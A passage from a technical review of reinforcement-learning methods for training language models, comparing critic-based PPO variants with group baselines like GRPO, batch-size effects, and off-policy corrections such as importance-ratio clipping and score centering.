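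Under the length-based rule, the final reward reaches early tokens through the critic, which has learned from full returns, rather than directly. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the full return's weight at the first token of a long answer approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or about two billionths with VAPO's setting. VAPO therefore still bootstraps heavily. According to the VAPO paper, Open-Reasoner-Zero, an earlier project that kept a critic but used Monte Carlo estimates, only matched GRPO and DAPO.

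Bootstrapping also lets training start before an answer is finished. Yang and colleagues describe T-PPO, which estimates advantages from partial rollouts and trains up to 2.5 times as fast. A group baseline can't be computed this early because it needs the final reward of every answer. Whether these benefits justify training a critic depends partly on batch size, which the next section covers.

### Restarting from the middle of an answer

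*VinePPO* (2024) assigns credit to individual steps without a critic. It returns to intermediate points in an answer, has the current policy write several continuations from each, and uses their average reward as the value of that point. If seven of eight continuations succeed when started just before a step, but only one succeeds when started just after it, the step was probably a mistake. Researchers in classical reinforcement learning already had this idea but could rarely use it, because they usually couldn't reset the environment to an intermediate state.

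VinePPO estimates values by Monte Carlo, running every continuation to the end. The estimates are unbiased for the policy that generated the continuations, but they take many tokens to compute. For a 10,000-token answer, eight continuations from each of 20 evenly spaced points would average about 5,000 tokens each, adding 800,000 tokens, or 80 times the length of the original answer. Each value would still have a standard error of up to 0.18, so the method could detect a disastrous step but would often miss a slightly harmful one.

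*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that VinePPO beat PPO on GSM8K and MATH. These are relatively short problems, where continuations take the fewest tokens. One way to reduce the computation is to estimate fewer values. SPO does this by dividing the reasoning into segments and estimating an advantage for each segment instead of each token.

Zhang also cites Matteson's finding that pasting text back into a model doesn't exactly reproduce its earlier computation. The resulting differences add noise to the estimated credit. A developer can measure this noise by repeating the same restart several times.

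### Finer credit from the group's own answers

Some answers in a GRPO group begin with the same tokens. TEMPO, introduced in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), arranges a group's answers in a tree that splits where they diverge. It sets the value of a shared beginning to the average reward of the answers that continue from it.

Suppose four of eight answers to a prompt are right, so the prompt has a value of 0.5. Four answers begin by factoring the equation, and three of them succeed, so the value after that choice is 0.75. The other four begin by substituting numbers, and only one succeeds, so the value is 0.25. TEMPO adds the change in value as a correction, which is +0.25 for factoring and −0.25 for substituting. The factoring answer that later failed also gets the +0.25. At tokens where no answers diverge, the correction is zero and the update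 is the same as in GRPO.

TEMPO needs no extra rollouts and uses roughly as much compute as GRPO. However, independently written answers soon stop sharing exact text. Once an answer is alone on its branch, TEMPO has nothing to compare it with, so an error 6,000 tokens in would usually get no correction specific to it.

*GRPO-λ* (2025) uses another classical tool, the eligibility trace, which is a fading record of recent actions. When a learning signal arrives, each earlier action receives a share of it, multiplied by $\lambda$ for each step back. With $\lambda = 0.99$, an action 100 steps back keeps 37% of the weight. GRPO-λ builds its traces from the tokens' log-probabilities, so it needs neither a critic nor additional answers.

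The reported gains from GRPO-λ are uneven. In four comparisons, each averaged over five mathematics tests, ordinary GRPO scored between 9% and 21%. One way of weighting the traces practically tied with GRPO in one comparison and beat it by 5.5 to 9.6 points in the other three. Another beat GRPO by 9.1 and 15.1 points in two comparisons but trailed it by 2.1 and 5.3 points in the other two. Yang and colleagues credit GRPO-λ, TEMPO and VinePPO with consistent improvements, but these results for GRPO-λ are less consistent than that.

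### Credit for states and turns

Agents working on the same task often reach the same situation by different routes. GiGPO, from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), uses these repeated states for comparisons. It gives an action the advantage

$$\hat{A} = \hat{A}^{E} + \omega\,\hat{A}^{S}$$

as *State2State* (2026) writes it. The first term is GRPO's advantage for the whole episode. The second compares the action with others taken from the same state, and $\omega$ sets its weight. To get the second term, according to *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), GiGPO subtracts the mean return of the actions in that state and divides by their standard deviation.

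Suppose five of eight attempts at a shopping task reach the same search page. Two agents open the first product and succeed, while three open another and fail. With no discount, the five returns have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49, so the successful clicks get a step-level advantage of +1.22 and the others get −0.82. GiGPO can make this comparison even if the agents reached the page on different turns.

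The grouping needs no critic and no new rollouts, but it works only if states recur, because a state visited only once provides no comparison. States can recur in a simulated shop because it has a limited number of pages. In software repair, two agents that have edited different files may never be in the same state again.

GiGPO has mostly outperformed GRPO. Zhang reports gains on ALFWorld and WebShop. *CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO beat one trained with GRPO by about four points on two sets of questions that require combining several documents, and by 1.5 points on a third. But in the AppWorld experiments discussed earlier, GiGPO only matched GRPO, even after the researchers removed its harmful discount.

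Treating a turn as one action also makes bootstrapping easier. If GAE runs over the tokens of a 64-turn task with $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has almost no weight at the first token. If GAE runs over turns instead, the final reward still has a weight of $0.95^{63}$, or about 4%, at the first turn.

Turn-PPO works this way, and Zhang reports that it improved on token-level PPO in WebShop and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. CAPO also places the critic's estimates at the boundaries between turns and gives every token in a turn the same advantage. To compare turns of different lengths, it adjusts the importance ratio by dividing by the square root of the turn's length, a compromise between multiplying the token ratios, which leads to long turns being clipped too often, and averaging their logarithms, which leads to them being clipped too rarely. Wang and colleagues report that CAPO beat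 PPO, GRPO and GiGPO on search tasks and on simulated household and shopping tasks. Having a critic was not enough by itself, since in the same tests ordinary PPO led GRPO on one set of search questions (38.0% to 36.8%) but trailed it on familiar household tasks (67.1% to 73.6%).

Restarting an agent can mean launching a new browser or restoring a codebase, so VinePPO's approach takes a lot of time and compute. AgentPRM avoids restarts by training a turn-level model with TD errors. Zhang reports that AgentPRM needed an eighth as many samples as a version trained on Monte Carlo labels. This result supports bootstrapping more strongly than the mathematics results do, because Monte Carlo estimation is slow and compute-intensive for agents.

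Other methods use a language model to judge each turn afterward. HCAPO, for example, has a model predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Zhang warns that this captures the judging model's prediction, which may differ from what would really have happened. Suppose an agent restarts a server only when a hidden fault is present, and every recorded attempt succeeds. The records would look the same whether restarting made success more or less likely, so no method could determine from them alone whether to reward the restart.

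### How neglected is credit assignment?

Yang and colleagues call credit assignment based on bootstrapping largely unexplored, but finer-grained credit assignment in general has received a lot of attention. Zhang found 69 papers on the subject from January 2024 through July 2026, 56 of which introduce a method as their main contribution. The methods range from splitting rewards with game theory to updating only the actions about which the model was uncertain. The search was not a systematic review, so the true number of papers is probably higher.

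Bootstrapping is rare in this work. Zhang labels only three of the 69 methods as temporal-difference (TD) methods (ArCHer, AgentPRM and TEMPO) and one, GRPO-λ, as using a $\lambda$-weighted return. TEMPO is a borderline case because it uses a TD formula but computes its values by averaging over finished answers, rather than learning one estimate from another.

The labels also miss some examples. Turn-PPO appears under a different heading, and the list omits VC-PPO, VAPO and T-PPO. Even with these and CAPO, there are only about ten methods. In 2024, ArCHer already trained a turn-level critic by bootstrapping from stored rollouts. Yang and colleagues describe critics trained on old data as unexplored for language models, even though they discuss ArCHer under hierarchical methods.

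Bootstrapping is also more common in language-model training than the claim suggests. Every PPO run with $\lambda = 0.95$ uses it, and this was a common setting for training on human preferences before GRPO removed the critic. Research on how to make bootstrapping work for long tasks is rare.

Bootstrapping needs a critic whose estimates change at the right moments, but it doesn't need intermediate rewards. The four-step example above had none, and its TD errors still identified the mistake. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to sparse rewards, which give a method no signal at each step to bootstrap from, but the VC-PPO and VAPO results suggest that poor critic training was a large part of the earlier failure.

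Many papers propose finer credit assignment, but they have not yet shown how much it helps. Zhang examined 42 of them in detail. Nearly all compared their method with one that gives every part of an episode the same credit, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget. Ten repeated the training, including only one of the 15 papers on reasoning. Zhang found no systematic study of whether a fixed budget is better used for many rollouts with crude credit or fewer with precise credit, but conjectured that precise credit becomes more useful as tasks get longer.

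## Training with or without a critic

Bootstrapping needs a critic, which takes a lot of memory. With the common AdamW optimizer, each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes for its weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. A critic with 7 billion parameters adds about 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100 processor. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes the move away from critics to their memory use and their frequent failure on long answers with sparse rewards. Sampling several answers to the same prompt gives a baseline without either problem, as long as generating them takes little compute.

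### Baselines from other answers

ReMax (2023) needs only one extra answer to set a baseline. The model samples an answer for training, then writes a second one by always choosing the most likely token, and the second answer's reward is subtracted from the first's. If the second answer is wrong, a correct sample gets +1 and a wrong one gets 0. If the second answer is right, a correct sample gets 0 and a wrong one gets −1.

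RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), from 2024, compares each answer with the average of the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

When four answers to the same prompt receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and each answer's baseline is the mean reward of the other three, the right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −0.33. GRPO's baseline is the mean of all four rewards, including the answer's own. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25.

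If the baseline includes the answer's own reward, it depends on the action, so the proof that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged no longer holds. But the harm is slight, because including that reward only multiplies every advantage by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the number of answers in the group (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026, *Le Critique*). This changes the size of the update but not its direction.

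Dividing by the standard deviation does change the direction. In a group of 16, a question with eight right answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the division doubles its advantages. A question with one or 15 right answers has a standard deviation of 0.24, so the division multiplies its advantages by 4.1. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), from 2025, omits the division for this reason, and also omits the division by answer length.

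For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the training objective from the average success rate $p$ to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, because each question's gradient becomes $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A developer might want the extra weight this gives to hard questions, as several of the curriculum methods do, but probably not the equal extra weight it gives to questions the model has nearly mastered.

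With pass-or-fail rewards the distortion is limited, because a group of 16 that contains both passes and failures can't have a standard deviation below 0.24. Graded rewards have no such minimum. Wei and colleagues compared both versions on simulated control tasks with graded rewards. The two scored nearly the same in all but one setting, where dividing by the standard deviation gave far too much weight to starting points whose rewards hardly varied. The choice may therefore matter more for rubric scores than for a mathematics verifier.

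SPO (single-stream policy optimization), also from 2025, samples one answer per prompt and compares its reward with a running estimate of the model's success rate on that prompt. If the estimate is 0.3, a right answer gets an advantage of +0.7 and a wrong one −0.3, before any rescaling over the batch. The estimate gives less weight to old results when the policy has changed a lot. SPO works best when training returns to the same prompts, since a new prompt has no earlier results to draw on.

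A simpler relative of SPO did badly in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its baseline was the mean of the last eight rewards for each prompt. After training, the model scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, about the same as before. This version did not adjust for changes in the policy, so the result is weak evidence about SPO itself.

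### GLM-5.2's return to PPO

The Chinese company Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO and switched to PPO for GLM-5.2. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the tasks had become so long that the developers split attempts into pieces, and they couldn't easily average those pieces.

Compaction splits an attempt into pieces at each summary. Suppose one attempt succeeds without a summary and another fails after three summaries, and so has four pieces. The average reward is 0.5 over attempts but 0.2 over pieces, because the failure counts four times. A developer could still average over attempts and give every piece its attempt's advantage. However, each later piece starts from a different summary, and some summaries describe a nearly finished task while others describe a hopeless one. A critic can estimate the chance of success from each starting point.

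Groups also cause delays when attempts vary in length, because a finished attempt has to wait for the slowest one in its group. The policy keeps changing during the wait, so the finished attempt becomes more outdated. Hou and colleagues' method, SAO, avoids the wait by using a critic with only one attempt per prompt. Z.ai used SAO for GLM-5.2, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists it in the recipe for the next model too.

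Z.ai's page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* reports 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for GLM-5.2, compared with 62.0 for GLM-5.1. Z.ai also changed the architecture and extended the context to a million tokens, so the critic's share of this gain is unknown. Hou and colleagues made a more controlled comparison on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that could run Python code while solving mathematics problems:

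| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT, November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 74.0% |

Most of the gain over GRPO comes from SAO's clipping, which excludes a token from the update if its importance ratio falls outside a set range. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so its scores were taken just before the collapse. The fair test of the critic is the difference between the last two rows, about four points on every test. On SWE-bench Verified, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO with the same clipping scored 27.0%, a difference of 14 tasks out of 500.

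### Training the critic well

The critic's lead depends on how it is trained. SAO updates the critic twice for each policy update so that its estimates can keep up with the changing policy. With a single update, scores fell to 95.0% on AIME and 69.8% on BeyondAIME. Hou and colleagues also found that the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, mainly because of the critic's attention layers, so they freeze those layers during reinforcement learning. Training them as well lowered the AIME score to 90.6%, below GRPO's score with the same clipping.

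SAO also skips tool outputs when it computes advantages, linking the last token of one turn directly to the first token of the next, but it still estimates a value for every token. With these per-token values, it scored 89.8% on AIME after 400 steps, compared with 87.3% and 85.8% for two versions with one value per turn. This conflicts with the results of Turn-PPO and CAPO, which did better with turn-level estimates on other tasks.

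In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) looked for the causes of instability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve. A sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% on such an easy set, but ordinary PPO collapsed.

Qi and colleagues first repaired the policy update. PPO limits the importance ratio, which restrains rare tokens much more than common ones, so they used DPPO, which limits the change in probability itself. With a limit of ten percentage points, for example, a token's probability could fall from 90% only to 80%, whereas PPO's usual limit would let it fall to 72%. A token at 1% could rise to 11%.

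This made training stable without bootstrapping, but lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made it unstable again. They kept that setting as a stress test and traced the instability to several common practices in critic training.

One is that the critic's output has no bounds. If the reward is 0 or 1 but the critic predicts 1.3, even a right answer gets a negative advantage under the full return, −0.3. Qi and colleagues pass the network's output $z$ through

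$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right)$$

which always stays between the lowest and highest possible rewards.

A poor critic can also be hard to detect. A critic's quality is often measured by explained variance, the share of the variation in its training targets that it predicts. When those targets contain the critic's own earlier estimates, explained variance can approach 100% even though the critic predicts the actual results poorly. As in VC-PPO, Qi and colleagues train the critic on final rewards alone, which steadied training and made explained variance meaningful again.

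They also stopped rescaling advantages over each batch. As the model masters its training problems, the true advantages shrink toward zero, and the updates should shrink with them. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation would turn advantages of ±0.01 into ±1, so noise would keep causing large policy updates. Subtracting the batch mean can also make a good token's advantage negative. For example, if the mean is 0.2, an advantage of 0.1 becomes −0.1.

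Their full recipe, BPCO, also ties $\lambda$ to the length of the answer, as VAPO does. On a larger set of about 40,000 problems, BPCO did better than both Dr. GRPO and a critic-based method without the bounded output and unscaled advantages. On models with up to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat the group baseline. BPCO sampled one answer per prompt, compared with 16 for Dr. GRPO, but it used 16 times as many prompts, so both generated the same number of rollouts. The comparison therefore shows that training with the critic gave better results from the same number of rollouts, but it doesn't test whether fewer would be enough.

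### Giving the critic the answer

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Such a critic is called privileged. In mathematics, its input might include the reference answer, which makes it much easier to judge whether a partial solution is likely to lead to the correct answer.

Extra information for the critic leaves the average gradient unchanged if, given the text so far, that information doesn't depend on the next token. The proof is the same as for a baseline that depends only on the state. Reference answers, rubrics, correct code patches, and the other answers in a group with their rewards all meet this condition, but the answer's own later tokens and reward don't. A critic that received that reward as input could predict it perfectly, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. The guarantee covers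 only a baseline subtracted from the full return, not bootstrapped estimates.

Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three kinds of puzzle, without bootstrapping. A privileged critic gave the highest training rewards in all four comparisons. The gain was largest in a Sudoku task where the model fills one cell per turn. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a partial grid is correct, while the privileged critic can check the grid against the solution. On a test of predicting what programs do, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean, but one that also received the other three answers and their rewards did better than both.

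Those results are training rewards, which may not carry over to new problems. Qi and colleagues found that a critic with the reference answer sped up learning on their small problem set, but the model's score on AIME 2025 also peaked and began to fall sooner. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a privileged critic explained 97% of the variation in reward at the last token, compared with 53% for an ordinary one, yet the accuracy of the trained models differed by no more than 0.3 points on average over five tests. The two critics were almost equally good near the start of an answer, when the model still has most of its choices to make, so the privileged critic's advantage may have come too late in the answer to affect accuracy much.

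### Smaller critics and mixed baselines

A critic can be smaller than the policy. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* uses several small critics, each trained on different prompts, in place of one large one. At 16 bytes per parameter, a critic with 1 billion parameters would need about 16 gigabytes, compared with 112 for one with 7 billion. Disagreement among the critics also roughly measures uncertainty. The method skips the policy update at tokens where the critics agree, on the grounds that there is little left to learn there, and removes the entropy bonus where they disagree strongly.

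Another option is to combine a critic with a group. TETHER, also from Venkatraman and colleagues, uses the baseline

$$b = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}} + \rho\,V_\phi(s)$$

where $b_{\text{group}}$ is the average reward of the other answers. The software chooses $\rho$ to predict the actual rewards as closely as possible. If the other answers average 0.5, the critic predicts 0.8 and $\rho$ is 0.25, the baseline is 0.575. A poor critic gets a $\rho$ near zero, which leaves the ordinary group baseline. This protects against a bad critic, but gives up the advantage of needing only one rollout per prompt.

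### How batch size changes the winner

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use only one batch size, and that size varies widely between papers. VAPO used 512 rollouts per batch, and SAO used 128. In November 2026, Wei and colleagues published a study that systematically varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In their study, PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective and differed only in how they estimated advantages.

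In the language-model runs, a 3-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems in up to 4,096 tokens, and a 4-billion-parameter agent carried out command-line tasks in up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. GRPO sampled up to 16 rollouts per prompt, while PPO sampled one. PPO's critic was first pretrained separately and received privileged information.

PPO's reliance on bootstrapping also varied. Under the length-based rule from VAPO, the parameter $\alpha$ sets how much weight the actual final reward has at the first token. The weight is almost zero at $\alpha = 0.1$, 14% at 0.5 and 51% at 1.5. These are the average test scores, in percent:

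| Task | Rollouts per batch | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agent | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
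| Terminal agent | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agent | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO did better than GRPO at small batch sizes on both kinds of task, but GRPO caught up as batches grew. This was expected under the task-dependent view, and it helps reconcile earlier results. SAO's batch size of 128 is in the range where a critic helped the terminal agent most. In mathematics, with batches of 1,024 rollouts or more, PPO did worse than GRPO when it used heavy bootstrapping and about as well when it used lighter bootstrapping.

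The other runs used small networks to control a pendulum and a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah. GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO when episodes were longer. On the pendulum, GRPO outperformed PPO with heavy bootstrapping from the smallest batch size, 4, when episodes had five actions, from 256 when they had 25, and only from 65,536 when they had 200. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions, GRPO never took the lead, and the two PPO versions with lighter bootstrapping were still ahead at the largest batch size.

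In these control tasks, removing bootstrapping altogether gave almost the same scores as $\alpha = 1.5$. Much of the critic's benefit can therefore come from its use as a baseline. VC-PPO's 12.5-point gain from a little bootstrapping on long reasoning may not be typical.

### Alignment and noise

Wei and colleagues explain the crossover by comparing each method's gradient with the true policy gradient, which is the average over infinitely many rollouts with exact credit assignment. They compare the gradients' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

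Two numbers describe each method. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine similarity between its average gradient and the true one. Its noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from one rollout, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected similarity is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise term, but the similarity cannot exceed $c$. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic usually lowers both the noise and the alignment, so it helps at first but later becomes a limit.

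Setting the two methods' similarities equal and squaring gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO. With the subscript P for PPO and G for GRPO, it is

$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2 - c_P^2}$$

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has 1.0 and 1,000. Then

$$B^* = \frac{0.64 \times 1{,}000 - 1 \times 100}{1 - 0.64} = \frac{540}{0.36} = 1{,}500$$

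The expected similarities on either side of this point are:

| Rollouts per batch | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

If PPO relied less on its critic and had an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 300, the crossover would move to about 6,200. Doubling the noise of both methods in the original example would move the crossover to 3,000.

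Gradient noise tends to grow with task length because every action contributes its own random gradient, and the single final reward multiplies them all. Wei and colleagues prove that the variance is at most proportional to the number of actions when the reward stays between 0 and 1. Increasing the number of actions from five to 200 raised GRPO's measured noise scale from 13 to 533 on the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah.

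The formula predicted the measured similarities closely in both control tasks. But it describes a single update to a fixed policy, and PPO and GRPO soon produce different policies. Wei and colleagues also didn't test its crossover predictions on language models, where adaptive optimizers and rollouts from slightly older policies weaken the link between gradient direction and progress.

### What the critic saves

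At small compute budgets, the critic saved more compute than it used. The terminal agent scored 33.8% with PPO and batches of 128, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed batches of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to reach about the same score, 32.9%. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. With pretraining included, a single PPO run would take about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. With batches of 2,048, however, GRPO matched PPO's accuracy with 18% to 29% less compute.

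The saving at small budgets may be overestimated, because the comparison is between runs with different batch sizes, and Wei and colleagues used the same policy learning rate for all of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*. In their GRPO experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch size without changing the learning rate required 67% more answers to reach a target score. When they raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, progress per answer stayed about the same over a 16-fold range of batch sizes.

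By that rule, GRPO's learning rate should have doubled between batches of 128 and 512. Every terminal run also stopped after 200 updates, so GRPO trained on 25,600 rollouts with the smaller batch and 102,400 with the larger one. GRPO might have reached the same score with small batches and more updates, or with large batches and fewer updates. PPO's lead at equal batch sizes is stronger evidence because both methods had the same number of rollouts and updates.

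The terminal results also come from one training run per setting, so the error estimates cover variation between repeated tests of a model but not between training runs. Both language models were small, and Wei and colleagues didn't vary the size of the critic. The critic for the terminal tasks received the hidden grading tests and the correct final state of the computer. An ordinary critic, without such privileged information, did about as well in mathematics, but they didn't try one on the terminal tasks. If privileged information helps most over many turns, as the Sudoku results suggest, PPO's lead would probably be smaller for a developer who doesn't have it.

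## Fresh or reused data

Most of the methods so far are on-policy, meaning that they train a model on text it has just written. There are many degrees between this and fully off-policy training:

| Data | Who wrote the rollouts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly on-policy | The model with exactly its current parameters | One update per batch, then fresh rollouts |
| Nearly on-policy | The same model a few gradient steps earlier | PPO with several updates per batch |
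| Stale | The same model up to dozens of updates earlier | Asynchronous training |
| Replayed | Older versions, whose rollouts serve more than once | A replay buffer |
| Demonstrations | A different, usually stronger model | LUFFY and CHORD |
| Offline | Any source, collected once and never refreshed | Preference tuning on a fixed dataset |

### Why large training runs use stale data

A synchronous training step can't finish until its slowest rollout does. Suppose 100 processors each run one rollout, and 99 of the rollouts take an hour while the last takes five. The processors do 104 hours of work in 500 hours of processor time, so they are idle 79% of the time.

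Asynchronous training avoids the wait by generating rollouts on some processors while others update the model and periodically send out new parameters. A rollout may therefore reach the trainer many updates after it began. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) notes that a single rollout can contain text from several versions of the model.

Asynchronous training saves a lot of time. In *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), asynchronous PPO cut the average training step on mathematics with tools from 411 seconds to 237. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched synchronous training on a long tool-use task in 40% of the time. *GLM-5* (2026) describes an asynchronous system for a model with 744 billion parameters. According to *HetRL* (2025), the drawbacks are that stale data lowers accuracy and a second copy of the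 model takes up memory.

### Two engines, two probabilities

Data can be off-policy even with a staleness of zero, because the program that generates text (the inference engine) and the one that computes gradients (the training engine) often assign different probabilities to the same token. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch with 32-bit precision.

Rounding is one reason, because the engines add numbers in different orders and the small differences build up. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format that has no 2.5, so (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Software bugs also cause differences, as does quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to speed up generation. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, the engines may also choose different parts for the same token.

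Most differences are small, but Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens that one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) found that precision differences alone triggered PPO's clipping and kept training from converging. Special software can make the engines agree more closely, but it uses the processors less efficiently.

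### Why exact correction fails on long texts

In principle, importance ratios correct for all of this. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

equals the ordinary policy gradient for the current policy, provided the old policy could have written every answer the current one can.

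The token ratios multiply, as they do within a long turn. Over 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000 if every ratio is 1.01 and about 0.00004 if every ratio is 0.99. Random deviations partly cancel, so deviations of 1% per token would typically change the product by a factor of only about 1.4. At 10% per token, the typical factor is about 24.

A few rollouts then dominate the update. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted rollouts a batch is worth. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If one of 64 rollouts has a weight of 100 and the others each have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 1.1. Huang and colleagues' method, VCPO, lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. VCPO kept training stable on data 128 updates old.

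Most methods avoid the product of token ratios by weighting each token by its own ratio. This leaves a bias because a token's own ratio doesn't correct for the text before and after it, which the old policy also generated.

### Limiting the ratio

Even single-token ratios can be very large for rare tokens, so nearly every method limits them. PPO's clipping removes a good token from the update once its ratio exceeds the upper limit. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced CISPO, which caps the ratio but keeps the token, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) still uses it. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps ratios similarly. IcePop, from *Every Step Evolves* (2025), removes a token whenever its ratio is too high or too low, on the grounds that its gradient is probably noise.

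The table shows the weight each rule gives to a token's gradient, before multiplying by the advantage. PPO's limits here are 0.8 and 1.2, CISPO's cap is 2, and IcePop keeps ratios from 0.5 to 2:

| Advantage | Ratio | PPO | CISPO | IcePop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Negative | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Negative | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of PPO's rule, which puts no upper limit on the weight of a bad token whose probability has risen.

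GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) uses one ratio for the whole answer but takes its root according to the answer's length:

$$\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so 1,000 ratios of 1.01 give 1.01 rather than their product, about 21,000. According to Yang and colleagues, the ratio covers the whole answer because the reward does too. But averaging can hide extreme token ratios. If one token has a ratio of 100 and the other 999 have a ratio of 1, GSPO's ratio is only 1.005. Taking the root also means that the ratio no longer corrects exactly for the difference between the policies.

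Each limit usually affects few tokens, but different limits affect different tokens. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that IcePop mainly removed tokens with ratios below 0.5, which a one-sided rule called CIS did not change. CIS mostly limited tokens to which the training engine assigned a probability near 1.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin traced much of the instability to a bias they call drift. Normally, a constant reward has no net effect on the model, because the pushes toward different tokens cancel. This is also why a baseline is harmless. The pushes cancel only if the policy being trained generated the tokens.

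Suppose the training engine gives tokens A and B a probability of 50% each, but the inference engine chooses A 60% of the time. Every answer earns a reward of 1. The average push on A's logit should be zero, but it is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

Training therefore makes A more likely, although A received no more reward than B. The updated parameters then go to the inference engine, which may again sample A more often than the training engine would. The error can grow with every round. Ordinary distillation doesn't have this problem because its teacher is fixed.

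GRPO's baseline reduces drift but doesn't remove it. The advantages in a group average to zero over whole answers, but not at every point within them. If half of the answers in a group succeed, but 80% of those that begin by factoring an equation do, the tokens after that beginning have a positive average advantage, and drift affects all of them.

Score centering subtracts the average push at each position:

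$$\hat{A}\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \sum_b \pi_{\text{old}}(b \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\right)$$

In the example, it subtracts 0.1 from each push, which makes the average zero. It needs no importance ratio, so no rare token can receive a huge weight.

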